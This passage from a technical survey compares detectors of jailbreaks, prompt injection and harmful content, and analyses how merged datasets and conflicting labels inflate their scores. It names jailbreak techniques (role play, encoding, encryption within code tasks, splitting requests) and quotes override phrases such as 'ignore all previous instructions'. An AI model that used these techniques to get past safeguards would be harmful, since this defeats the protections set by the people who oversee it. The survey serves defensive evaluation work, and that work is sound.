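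A test in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) probably shows the result of ignoring this advice. The researchers gave six filters 417 plain harmful prompts and 417 harmless prompts on matching topics. Prompt Guard, which they describe by its three original labels, flagged all 834. That would be expected if they counted both attack labels as detections, since nearly every prompt tells or asks a model to do something.

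Prompt Guard also caught close to 100% of the prompts from most jailbreaks in the same study, but this means very little because it flags everything. Xin and colleagues still count it among the effective filters when they conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack they tried. OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model they used as a filter, provides better evidence for that conclusion. It caught more than 90% of the prompts from most attacks, though it also flagged 14% of the harmless prompts.

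Meta removed the injection label from Prompt Guard 2 in 2025. The label was meant for text that might make a model follow instructions unintentionally, and Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card* says it was removed because it was too broad to be useful. The new version has only two labels, "benign" and "malicious", and "malicious" covers any explicit attempt to override instructions. Meta presents the detector as an addition to filters for harmful content, since it targets prompts that people write to get past such filters.

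Meta compared the two versions of Prompt Guard on a private benchmark built from datasets it had not used for training. At a false positive rate of 1%, the first version had a recall of 21.2%. The second version's larger model, with 86 million parameters, reached 97.5%, and its smaller model reached 88.7%. Meta attributes the improvement to a new training objective that discourages the model from fitting its benign examples too closely.

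The first version's 21.2% is far below the 97.5% recall that Meta originally reported for it on jailbreaks from an unfamiliar dataset. The 97.5% came with a false positive rate of 3.9%, and the test data were different. A detector can rank most attacks above most benign prompts and still miss most attacks when the operator sets a strict threshold.

### Hazard categories and combined labels

Llama Guard, Meta's other family of detectors, classifies prompts and responses by hazard category. *Some Safety and Security tests using LlamaGuard 4 12B and PromptGuard2* (2025), a post on Hugging Face's community blog, reproduces a list of 14 categories very similar to the one in Llama Guard 4's instructions. The categories include violent crimes, defamation, privacy and election misinformation, and each describes content that an AI model should not create.

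None of the 14 categories covers attempts to get past safeguards, although one covers the abuse of code interpreters. Under this list, the rumour request is defamation and the farewell note is safe, whether or not they come in a jailbreak wrapper.

Other developers have put both kinds of label in one model, as Alibaba's Qwen team did in Qwen3Guard (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). Eight of its nine categories are harms, such as violence or copyright violation. The ninth is "jailbreak", defined in the same words Meta used for the jailbreak label in the first Prompt Guard. This category applies only to inputs, because responses are categorized by the harm they could do.

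Listing "jailbreak" as a category alongside harms makes it awkward to label a prompt that contains both. The Qwen team had several models label its training data and kept the category they predicted most often for each example. The wrapped rumour request could end up as "jailbreak" or as "unethical acts", which includes defamation. The wrapped farewell note fits only "jailbreak", although the scheme defines "unsafe" as content that most people would consider harmful in most situations.

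*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a small detector from the company Fastino Labs that labels, all at once, whether a prompt is safe, which of 14 harm categories it belongs to and which of 11 jailbreak strategies it uses. The training labels do not keep harm and technique apart, even though the detector reports them separately.

The training data came from WildGuardTrain, in which people had already marked prompts as safe or unsafe. The Fastino team asked GPT-4.1 to choose one of the 11 strategies for each unsafe prompt. They gave every safe prompt the technique label "benign" by default, without any check. If the wrapped farewell note were in the data and marked safe, it would teach the detector that the wrapper is not a technique.

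The procedure also has no label for requests that use no technique. If GPT-4.1 followed the instruction literally, it had to assign one of the 11 strategies even to the plain rumour request. Having a technique label would then mean the same as being unsafe.

IBM's Granite Guardian also handles both. IBM's documentation lists jailbreaking as a type of harm, alongside social bias and violence, and defines it as deliberately manipulating an AI to generate harmful, undesired or inappropriate content. *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*, the card for a newer version, instead defines a jailbreak as deliberate evasion of safeguards or ethical boundaries. Under this definition, restricted output is often the aim but no longer seems to be required. An evasion attempt that asks for nothing harmful is therefore easier to count as a jailbreak, though the wrapped farewell note remains a doubtful case, as it is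 under the MLCommons definition.

### Cloud services

Microsoft's Prompt Shields, formerly called Jailbreak risk detection, has one detector for attacks by users and another for instructions hidden in documents. Microsoft divides user attacks into four groups: attempts to change the system's rules, invented conversations inserted into a prompt, role play, and encoding. Role play includes treating the system as if it had emotions or opinions.

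Microsoft's examples of attacks include a request to talk only in URL encoding, which replaces special characters in web addresses with codes. The request is harmless in itself, and a web developer might make it out of curiosity. Microsoft's definition therefore covers some adversarial benign prompts on purpose. It does not cover plain harmful requests, because users who make them aren't trying to get around the rules.

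Amazon Web Services (AWS) divides prompt attacks into three types by their aim in *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. Jailbreaks are designed to bypass a model's safety features and generate harmful content, prompt injections override the developer's instructions, and prompt leakage covers attempts to extract the system prompt or other confidential settings. AWS's example of an injection is a user who tells a bank's chatbot to ignore everything earlier, become a chef and explain how to bake a pizza. AWS offers the attack filter as one of its harmful content categories, beside hate, insults, sexual content, violence and misconduct. The pizza request therefore falls under "harmful content", although AWS's definition of injection does not require harm.

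AWS also warns that a developer's instructions can look just like an attack, since both may tell the model who it is and what it should do. The same sentence can be a legitimate instruction or an attack, depending on who wrote it, so developers have to mark which text came from the user. For the standard ways of calling a model, the service does not check unmarked text for attacks.

Google separates the two problems more fully. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes one filter for prompt injection and jailbreaks and another for harmful content such as hate speech and harassment, each with its own threshold. For a first deployment, Google suggests flagging hate speech and harassment only at high confidence, but attacks at medium confidence or above. It says the most sensitive setting may suit attacks, where a miss can have serious consequences, but advises against it for general harmful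 content because it would block too many innocent prompts.

Here is how the stated definitions apply to two of the running examples. For GLiGuard, the entries follow the training labels.

| Detector | Rumour request, plain | Farewell note in the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | benign | jailbreak |
| Prompt Guard 2 | benign | malicious |
| Llama Guard | unsafe (defamation) | safe |
| Qwen3Guard | unsafe (unethical acts) | jailbreak |
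| GLiGuard | unsafe, with a technique | safe, without a technique |
| Microsoft Prompt Shields | no attack | attack |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | probably insults or misconduct | prompt attack |
| Google Model Armor | probably harassment | injection or jailbreak |
| Granite Guardian | harm | doubtful |

### Detection rates by kind of prompt

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how several detectors treat different kinds of prompt. Fomin works at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. The benchmark combines 18 public datasets, for a total of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. "Malicious" here includes plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract hidden information.

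The harmful requests are the 920 entries of AdvBench and HarmBench, some of which come with a passage of context. The jailbreaks come from WildJailbreak and a smaller multilingual collection. Fomin tested five detectors: the 86-million-parameter version of Prompt Guard 2, Llama Guard 3, two that the companies ProtectAI and deepset built to detect prompt injection, and Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model that Fomin prompted to label each prompt safe or unsafe. The table shows the share of prompts each detector flagged.

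| Kind of prompt | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 | ProtectAI | deepset | Llama 3.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% | 0.0% | 99.8% | 85.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% | 73.6% | 96.6% | 60.0% |
| Injections in emails and other documents | 37.3% | 27.4% | 8.0% | over 99.9% | 7.1% |
| Attempts to extract a password | 100.0% | 15.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 31.8% |
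| Benign prompts | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.2% | 82.4% | 4.4% |

Llama Guard catches nearly all plain harmful requests and misses most jailbreaks, as its hazard list suggests. Some of those misses may be correct, because about a third of the jailbreaks come from the multilingual collection, which is named prompt_injections. If these prompts override instructions without asking for anything harmful, they don't belong to any hazard category.

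Prompt Guard 2 flags 36.7% of the plain harmful requests, or about 340 of the 920. A request from AdvBench makes no attempt to override instructions, so each of these flags is a false positive by Meta's definition, but Fomin's benchmark counts it as a success. Prompt Guard 2 flags only 0.4% of ordinary benign prompts, which suggests that a harmful subject alone makes a flag about 90 times as likely.

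The most informative measure of a detector of techniques is how much more often it flags jailbreaks than plain harmful requests. For Prompt Guard 2, the difference is only 11.8 percentage points. ProtectAI's detector separates the two far better, flagging 73.6% of jailbreaks and no plain harmful requests. That 0% is the correct result for a detector of prompt injections, though Fomin describes it as a failure to catch harmful requests. The comparison slightly favours ProtectAI's detector, which also flags more benign prompts. With a lower threshold, Prompt Guard 2 would catch more jailbreaks but also flag more plain harmful requests.

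The deepset detector flags almost everything, including 82.4% of benign prompts, so its high detection rates are not very informative. Many of Fomin's benign prompts are emails from the Enron corpus or general instructions, which look quite different from the legitimate prompts in deepset's dataset.

The three scores of 100% for password extraction also need some caution. The prompts come from the password games Mosscap and Gandalf, and HiddenLayer found benign messages among the Mosscap entries. Fomin placed the same system prompt before each one, telling the model to keep a password secret whatever the user's instructions. The three detectors received each conversation as a single text, so they may have reacted to the system prompt. AWS warns that detectors can confuse developers' instructions with attacks in this way. Llama Guard flagged only 15.2% of the same conversations.

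Even the wording of the definition makes a large difference for the general-purpose model. Fomin tested Llama 3.1 with four versions of its instructions on 10,054 prompts, some benign and some with injections hidden in documents. The model caught 11.0% of the injections with the basic version, which asks only for "safe" or "unsafe". Naming indirect injection in the instructions raised this to 23.5%, and adding three examples raised it to 46.0%.

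Telling the model to act as a security analyst brought the figure to 93.0%. With that instruction, the model also flagged 18.9% of benign prompts and, in one dataset, 91.1% of the benign emails.

### How the mix of prompts changes the ranking

Suppose a company wants to compare Prompt Guard 2 with Llama Guard and builds a test set of plain harmful requests and jailbreaks, all labelled "malicious". Let h be the share of plain harmful requests, so that 1 − h is the share of jailbreaks. With Fomin's rates, the recall of each detector is a weighted average:

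Prompt Guard 2: 0.367h + 0.485(1 − h) = 0.485 − 0.118h

Llama Guard: 0.974h + 0.289(1 − h) = 0.289 + 0.685h

The two models have equal recall when 0.196 = 0.803h, which gives h ≈ 0.24. Prompt Guard 2 has the higher recall if fewer than about 24% of the positive examples are plain harmful requests, and Llama Guard does if more are.

| Share of plain harmful requests | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard |
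|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.5% | 28.9% |
| 10% | 47.3% | 35.8% |
| 24% | 45.7% | 45.3% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 63.2% |
| 100% | 36.7% | 97.4% |

The detectors are the same in every row. The dataset's creator determines which one scores higher by choosing how many requests to copy from lists such as AdvBench, often without treating this as a choice about definitions. In Fomin's collection, the 920 harmful requests make up about 23% of the two groups combined. At that mix the detectors nearly tie, at about 46% and 45%, and a few dozen more AdvBench entries would put Llama Guard ahead.

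The coefficient of h is the difference between a detector's rates on the two kinds of prompt. Recall falls fastest for ProtectAI's detector, at 0.736(1 − h). It is higher than Llama Guard's when plain harmful requests make up less than about 31% of the test set, and zero when they make up all of it. A company that reads only the overall recall could reject ProtectAI's detector for not flagging plain harmful requests, even though its definition excludes them.

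The calculation holds the rates fixed, but prompts from other datasets would give different rates and move the point where the ranking changes. The detectors' false positive rates also differ, so higher recall alone does not make one the better choice.

### A test with newly written questions

The Hugging Face post reports a test of whether Prompt Guard 2 leaves plain harmful requests unflagged, using 2,087 synthetic questions about sex crimes, violent crimes and self-harm, some harmful and some harmless. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 37 of them, and 36 of those were harmful. The error rates reported for other detectors on the same questions imply that about 1,190 were harmful, so Prompt Guard 2 flagged around 3% of the harmful questions, one-twelfth of Fomin's figure.

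Fomin's test used short commands from two lists that many researchers have reused, while the second test used new questions. Meta trained Prompt Guard 2 partly on public datasets of jailbreaks and injections. If any of those datasets contained AdvBench requests labelled as attacks, as MoJE's training data did, the detector may have learned to recognise those specific requests.

In the Hugging Face post, the author suggests a broader cause: during training, the detector probably saw many jailbreaks with harmful payloads but few plain harmful requests. The two explanations are compatible.

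Llama Guard also did worse on the new questions. Version 4 missed between 21% and 22% of the harmful ones in three runs and flagged no harmless ones. One of the missed questions asked for tips on posting intimate photos of a former partner online. Fomin's 97.4% is for version 3, but the version probably explains only a small part of the gap. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives version 4 lower F1 scores than version 3 on all seven English sets of prompts, but on HarmBench the difference is only 97.2 against 99.0. F1 combines recall with the share of flagged prompts that are actually harmful.

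General-purpose models made a different trade-off on the same questions. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini missed no harmful questions but flagged about 7% of the harmless ones. The smaller GPT-5 nano missed about 4% of the harmful questions and flagged less than 1% of the harmless ones. The author acknowledges that some labels may be wrong because a language model generated the questions.

The author collected jailbreak prompts published between 1 July and 20 August 2025 and kept the 22 that still worked on DeepSeek V3. All 22 contained the same question about making an illegal drug. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 17 (77%). With so few prompts, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 57% to 90%.

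The method may also have made the detector look slightly worse than it is. Prompt Guard 2 reads at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so the author split longer prompts and flagged them only if most segments looked malicious. This rule would miss a jailbreak with one suspicious paragraph among several ordinary ones. Meta, by contrast, recommends splitting long prompts to find a violation anywhere in them.

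### How techniques hide or reveal a request

Xin and colleagues examine the technique itself more closely by applying different attack methods to the same 417 harmful prompts. The next table shows how many of the resulting prompts the filters Llama Guard and InjecGuard caught before the prompts reached the model Vicuna. InjecGuard is an injection detector whose developers tried to reduce false alarms.

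| Form of the request | Llama Guard | InjecGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96% | 47% |
| With a readable suffix (AdvPrompter) | 93% | 11% |
| Reworded by another model (PAIR) | 82% | 50% |
| Split into smaller parts (DrAttack) | 59% | 30% |
| Encrypted within a programming task (CodeChameleon) | 35% | 100% |

Llama Guard's detection rate falls as the harmful request becomes harder to read. A readable suffix leaves the request in plain words, and Llama Guard catches it almost as often as without the suffix. Encryption hides the subject but makes the prompt look very unusual, and InjecGuard catches all the encrypted prompts. Fomin's single figure of 28.9% for Llama Guard therefore depends heavily on which jailbreaks were in the benchmark.

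InjecGuard also flagged 47% of the plain harmful prompts, compared with 6% of harmless prompts on matching topics. Like Prompt Guard 2 in Fomin's test, it flags harmful requests that contain no injection. Because the topics match, the mention of a dangerous subject cannot explain the whole difference.

A hazard classifier that also checks responses can catch attacks it missed in the prompt, because the harmful answer to a disguised request is often in readable form. In attacks on GPT-4o, Llama Guard flagged 39% of the encrypted prompts and 85% of the responses to them. Only 13% got past both checks.

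### Separate or combined detectors

*Some Safety and Security tests using LlamaGuard 4 12B and PromptGuard2* argues for strictly separate detectors for jailbreaks and unsafe content. New jailbreaks appear constantly, while the definition of unsafe content varies by application, so developers should be able to update either detector without changing the other. This works only if the jailbreak detector ignores harmful requests that contain no jailbreak. Suppose a website for crime writers relaxes its hazard filter to allow questions about poison. If its jailbreak detector has also learned to flag poison, it will still block some writers' questions and log those writers as attackers.

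Fomin's results give some support to specialisation. Fomin trained one classifier on all kinds of malicious prompts and tested it on datasets it had not been trained on. With its threshold set to match Llama Guard's false positive rate, the classifier caught 63.9% of plain harmful requests, while Llama Guard caught 97.4%. With the threshold set to match Prompt Guard 2's much lower false positive rate, it caught 20.4% of jailbreaks, while Prompt Guard 2 caught 48.5%.

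Llama Guard is meant to flag plain harmful requests and Prompt Guard 2 is meant to flag jailbreaks, and each flagged more of its own kind of prompt than the combined classifier did. But the combined classifier flagged 55.6% of jailbreaks, compared with 28.9% for Llama Guard, and 45.8% of plain harmful requests, compared with 36.7% for Prompt Guard 2. Meta may have trained its detectors on some of the datasets used in the test, which would have made the test easier for them than for the combined classifier.

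An operator can also run both specialists, Llama Guard and Prompt Guard 2, and block a prompt if either flags it. At Fomin's rates, the pair would catch at least 97.4% of plain harmful requests and between 48.5% and 77.4% of jailbreaks, depending on how often both detectors flag the same ones. It would also flag between 3.0% and 3.4% of benign prompts, so adding Prompt Guard 2 to Llama Guard would raise the false positive rate by at most 0.4 percentage points.

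Many detectors are already fast, which weakens the usual objection that using two adds time and cost. Xin and colleagues measured about 28 milliseconds per example for Llama Guard and 30 for InjecGuard, including checks on both prompt and response. Run one after the other, the two would take less than a tenth of a second, and a system can also run them at the same time. Some detectors are much slower. Zaratiana and colleagues report that the largest Qwen3Guard needs 426 milliseconds for a short text on one graphics processor, compared with 26 for GLiGuard.

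A better argument for combined detection is that one model could consider faint signs of harm and evasion together. A vague question about locks inside a slightly odd story, for example, might score just below the threshold on each of two separate detectors. *Granite Guardian* (2025) also presents broad coverage in one model as an advantage, and says that the model finds jailbreak attempts that traditional detectors often overlook.

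A detector with a combined list of labels can still be good at recognising harm. Qwen3Guard has "jailbreak" among its categories. When the Hugging Face author later ran the largest Qwen3Guard on the same synthetic questions, it missed about 6% of the harmful ones, far fewer than Llama Guard 4, and flagged at most 0.3% of the harmless ones.

The reason for a flag may not matter much to an operator who refuses every flagged prompt in the same way. If Prompt Guard 2 is the only filter, its flags on plain harmful requests are useful, though unintended. The reason matters more when different flags lead to different actions. A plain question about self-harm might call for a helpline number, while repeated attempts to override instructions might call for an account review. Meta recommends Prompt Guard 2 for identifying people who misuse a system, but mistaking a harmful request for an attack misrepresents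 what the user did.

One model can serve these purposes if it labels harm and technique separately, so the case for separate labels is stronger than the case for separate models. GLiGuard does this, and Zaratiana and colleagues tested how much each output contributes to the verdict on a prompt. They started with the model's basic "safe" or "unsafe" judgement, then let the other outputs change "safe" to "unsafe" but never the reverse. The scores are F1.

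| Outputs used | SimpleSafetyTests | OpenAI Moderation | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 93.4 | 73.0 | 87.0 |
| Safety and harm category | 97.7 | 69.0 | 87.7 |
| Safety and jailbreak strategy | 95.6 | 70.3 | 87.2 |
| All three | 98.7 | 66.9 | 87.3 |

Letting the technique output change the verdict raises the average score by only 0.2 points, and the Fastino team concludes that the basic judgement already catches most jailbreaks. The training labels suggest that the technique output may instead have learned little more than a second version of "unsafe". The result on SimpleSafetyTests is consistent with this. Its prompts are unambiguous harmful requests, probably with no jailbreak technique, yet the score there rises by 2.2 points, which can happen only if the model assigns jailbreak strategies to some of them.

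The default version of GLiGuard leaves the technique output out of its verdict, but its harm output can still flag a harmless prompt that uses a jailbreak technique. In one error the team lists, GLiGuard applied the label "unethical conduct" to a harmless prompt that told the model to ignore all previous instructions and act as an experienced marketer. To tell technique and harm apart, it would have needed training examples with a technique and no harm, but the default label had marked every safe prompt as having no technique.

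## What a classifier learns from merged datasets

Developers often merge public datasets because each one is small or covers only a few kinds of attack. The merged corpus has a single "malicious" label, although the label may have been defined differently in each original dataset. The corpus can therefore contain nearly identical prompts with opposite labels. How a classifier handles such prompts affects both its test scores and how it treats real users.

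### Two corpora that disagree

In a hypothetical example, corpus A contains 1,000 plain harmful requests, all labelled positive. Corpus B contains 1,000 similar requests, but it was built to study prompt injection, so they are all labelled negative because none contains an injection. Each set of labels is correct by its own definition. A developer merges the two corpora and trains a classifier to estimate the probability p that a prompt is positive.

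Suppose the classifier can't tell which corpus a request came from. Training usually minimises log loss, which is −ln(p) for a positive example and −ln(1 − p) for a negative one. If all 2,000 requests get the same p, the average loss is:

L(p) = −0.5 ln(p) − 0.5 ln(1 − p)

The loss is lowest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.693. Neither a larger model nor more data of the same kind would do better. Half of the answers disagree with the labels at any threshold.

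Now suppose that corpus A phrases its requests as commands and corpus B phrases them as questions. A classifier can bring the loss close to zero by giving every command a probability near 1 and every question a probability near 0. Phrasing has nothing to do with safety, but it is the only feature that predicts the contradictory labels, so the classifier learns to identify which corpus a request came from.

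The developer probably won't notice. If the test set is a random sample of the merged corpus, it has the same two styles, and the classifier gets a perfect score. With real users, it flags "Write a false rumour about my colleague" and passes "Could you write a false rumour about my colleague?"

If corpus A has 3,000 requests and corpus B still has 1,000, the best single probability rises to 0.75, with an average loss of 0.562. At a threshold of 0.5, a classifier that can't recognise the source flags every request. Its outputs match all of corpus A's labels and none of corpus B's, so its accuracy is 75%. It effectively applies corpus A's definition because corpus A is larger. Recognising the source would still remove all of the loss.

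### Merged corpora in practice

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) combine 6,000 prompts from four sources and point out that the positive label has two meanings. It means a harmful instruction in AdvBench and a prompt injection in the deepset and xTRam1 datasets. Of the 3,178 positive prompts, 520 are labelled as harmful instructions and 2,658 as prompt injections. AdvBench supplies only positive prompts and the fourth source, Chatbot Arena, only benign ones, so the source alone determines the label for these two datasets, which make up 29% of the corpus.

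Mishra and colleagues then use a different label, which records whether a model's response complied with a malicious intent. Five existing detectors initially had F1 scores between 0.11 and 0.60 on this label when given both prompt and response. Further training on the new labels raised the scores to between 0.65 and 0.81. The researchers attribute the low initial scores to the different label definitions the detectors had learned. Some of the improvement may also come from the detectors recognising which dataset a prompt came from, because the training and test prompts were drawn from the same four datasets.

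*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) pools AdvBench, JailbreakBench and deepset's dataset for training. It describes the AdvBench prompts as "jailbreak-style", although they are plain requests, which makes the difference between harmful requests and jailbreaks easier to miss.

Near-identical prompts also sometimes have opposite labels in different datasets. Goehausen and Sousa (2026) call such conflicts the most common hidden data-quality problem in combined benchmarks. In *Gate AI*, they evaluate a detector on 16 public benchmarks, check for these conflicts, and have people relabel the prompts. A search for duplicates cannot find the conflict in the illustration, because those requests are similar in meaning but not in wording.

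A neighbouring field has measured what conflicting annotations may cost. *Label Unification for Cross-Dataset Generalization in Cybersecurity NER* (2025) is about software that finds the names of things like malware and hacker groups in security reports. The researchers converted four datasets to one set of labels and expected a model trained on all four to beat models trained on one. It did worse on every dataset:

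| Dataset | Trained on that dataset only | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| DNRTI | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| AttackER | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| APTNER | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| CyNER | 0.73 | 0.67 |

The researchers suspect that conflicting annotations lowered the F1 scores, though they say other effects of training may contribute. Their model seems to have behaved more like the classifier that can't recognise an example's source, since one that could would have kept its score on each dataset.

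### Leaving one dataset out

Most evaluations of safety classifiers would not reveal that a classifier had learned to recognize which dataset a prompt came from. In five-fold cross-validation, a common method, researchers shuffle all the prompts and divide them into five parts. They train on four parts and test on the fifth, repeating until each part has served as the test. Every source dataset therefore appears in both the training and test data.

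Fomin compares cross-validation with leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO) on the collection of 18 datasets and 105,000 prompts. For each dataset D_i, the LODO score is:

LODO_i = Metric(f trained on every dataset except D_i, tested on D_i)

The classifier f is a linear probe. It takes the 4,096 numbers that Llama 3.1 computes at the end of the user's message, multiplies each by a learned coefficient and adds the results. Fomin's main metric is AUC, also called AUROC.

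In cross-validation the probe's AUC is 0.996, and on official test sets from the same sources it is 0.997. Under LODO it falls to 0.912. The share of malicious-benign pairs that the probe ranks in the wrong order rises from 0.4% to 8.8%, which is 22 times as many. Probes on three other models show the same pattern:

| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, LODO | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
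| Gemma 3, 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 3.5, 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5, 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The cross-validation scores are nearly identical, so a developer would have no reason to prefer one model over another based on them. Under leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation, however, the worst probe makes about twice as many ranking errors as the best.

For six datasets that have official test sets, Fomin also reports the accuracy of the Llama probe with and without that dataset in training:

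| Dataset | Included in training | Left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav/prompt-injection | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron emails | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset/prompt-injections | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| xTRam1 | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples of prompts, so small gaps between them mean little. The deepset test set has only 116 prompts, so its margin of error is about seven points. The gap for jayavibhav's dataset is large. Half of its prompts are benign, so random guessing would score 50%, and the probe scores only 69%.

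Fomin merges two password games, which leaves 17 datasets for this test. Six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so for most of the collection the source determines the label. Single-class datasets do not explain the whole gap, because on five datasets with a more even mix of labels, accuracy under leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation was still 12.5 points lower than in cross-validation.

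Scores can also be too high because a detector has already seen the test prompts in training. *Independent Jailbreak Datasets for LLM Guardrail Evaluation*, which describes a dataset made for a thesis, compares the training data of several jailbreak classifiers with the prompts in popular red-teaming tools and reports that on average over 65% of those prompts were also in the training data. LODO prevents this overlap only if the datasets don't share prompts. In Fomin's collection, the only exact duplicates across datasets were benign.

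### Shortcut features

Fomin trained a classifier to name the dataset that each prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among the 18 datasets. Its inputs were the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts a model's internal numbers into a much longer list, in which most numbers are zero for any given text. The autoencoder for Llama 3.1 produces 131,072 features, of which about 47 are nonzero at a time. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept, such as role play or email formatting.

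A classifier that could use the source does not necessarily do so. Fomin therefore trained a safety classifier on the same features, retrained it with each dataset left out in turn, and measured how far each feature's coefficient changed. The retention of feature j is:

r_j = the smallest value over i of w_j(−i) / w_j

Here w_j is the coefficient after training on all the datasets, and w_j(−i) is the coefficient after training on all of them except dataset i. If a feature's coefficient is 2.0 in the full classifier and drops to 0.4 without Mosscap, its retention is at most 0.2. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5.

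For Llama 3.1, 14 of the 50 features with the largest coefficients (28%) were shortcuts, compared with 22 of 50 (44%) for Gemma 3. The share depends on the cutoff, and for Llama it ranges from 14% at a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

Fomin divides Llama's 14 shortcuts into two groups. Eight hardly separate malicious from benign prompts and work mainly by identifying which dataset a prompt came from. The other six separate the two classes well, but only while certain datasets are in the training data. One of these keeps just 3% of its coefficient when jayavibhav's dataset is left out. In the illustration, a feature for harmful subjects would behave like this, because it predicts a positive label in corpus A and a negative one in corpus B. Fomin does not examine whether differences in definition produced any of the six.

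A feature that correctly detects an attack can still look like a shortcut on the retention test if only one dataset contains that kind of attack, because the feature loses its coefficient when that dataset is left out. Mosscap accounts for six of the shortcuts, more than any other dataset, and for most of the collection's password-extraction prompts. A feature that responds to requests for a password may therefore count as a shortcut even though it is a reasonable sign of an attack.

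Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, give another reason to think that public datasets contain easy cues. They trained probes on different numbers of labelled examples, and on several public safety datasets 32 examples were enough to bring the probes close to their best possible score. They say that in many of these datasets the label can be read from the words alone. For a harder test, they wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in the words that determine the label. In their jailbreak data, both prompts in a pair have the same wrapper, so a probe can't use the wrapper to tell them apart.

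### Attempts to close the gap

Fomin tried seven standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on the source of its examples. Six used Llama 3.1 and the last used Gemma 3.

| Method | Change under LODO, in points |
|---|---|
| Penalise the classifier if the dataset is recognisable from its internal features | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the model's activations that best predict the dataset | −1.75 |
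| Weight prompts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Give each attack category equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and benign prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Switch off the 22 shortcut features | +0.7 |

None of the changes comes close to the gap of at least eight points. The first method's average change was small, but its results were unstable. It raised accuracy by 13 points on one dataset and lowered it by 9 on another, and Fomin found no settings that worked reliably.

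The most informative failure was removing the directions that identify the dataset. This raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of injections in emails, but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, a set of injections in the output of tools. Removing 16 random directions changed the score by only 0.02 points, which supports Fomin's conclusion that information about the dataset and information about safety partly overlap.

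Contradictory labels would make some of these methods fail for a simpler reason. In the illustration, weighting prompts by the inverse of their dataset's size changes the 3 to 1 ratio back to 1 to 1, and the best probability moves from 0.75 to 0.5. The classifier no longer follows the larger dataset, but it still has no definition of its own. Hiding which dataset each request came from would have the same result, because the labels on those requests depend only on their source.

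### What the gap can't show

Leaving a dataset out of training removes its style, topics and kinds of attack as well as its labelling rule, so Fomin's 8.4 points can't be attributed to inconsistent definitions alone.

A probe's detection rate on datasets left out of training can vary widely even when the definition of a positive stays the same. AdvBench and HarmBench are both lists of harmful requests, and every prompt in them is positive. The Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench prompts when trained without AdvBench, but only 42.8% of HarmBench prompts when trained without HarmBench. One likely reason is that some HarmBench prompts include a long passage of context. Another is that AdvBench, which remains in training when HarmBench is left out, consists largely of near-duplicates, so the probe learns less from its 520 entries than it would from 520 distinct requests.

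Reading the activations a few tokens later, at the very end of the formatted prompt, raised the figure for HarmBench to 65.0% and for AdvBench to 97.7%. The choice of model can matter even more. With InjecAgent left out, the probe on Llama 3.1 caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's prompts, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none. The prompts and labels were the same, so a difference in definition cannot explain the gap.

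Definitions may still have contributed, because any plain harmful requests in the benign half of jayavibhav's dataset would train the probe to label HarmBench's requests benign. LODO cannot separate this effect from the effect of style.

When Fomin switched off all 14 shortcuts in the Llama classifier, the average AUC on the mixed datasets only fell from 0.867 to 0.866, as other features took over their role. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap, and treats retention as a diagnostic tool. The results show that cross-validation greatly overestimates how well a classifier handles new data, but they do not establish how much of the problem is about definitions.

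### Strict and loose labels

A more direct way to measure disagreement about definitions is to keep the model and the prompts fixed and change only what counts as unsafe. Qwen3Guard makes this possible because it has a third label, "controversial", between "safe" and "unsafe". In strict mode a controversial prompt counts as unsafe, and in loose mode it counts as safe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives F1 scores for both modes. These are for the largest version:

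| Benchmark | Strict | Loose | Loose minus strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | +13.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 | +12.5 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 | −1.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | −2.1 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 | −3.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | −3.6 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | −15.4 |

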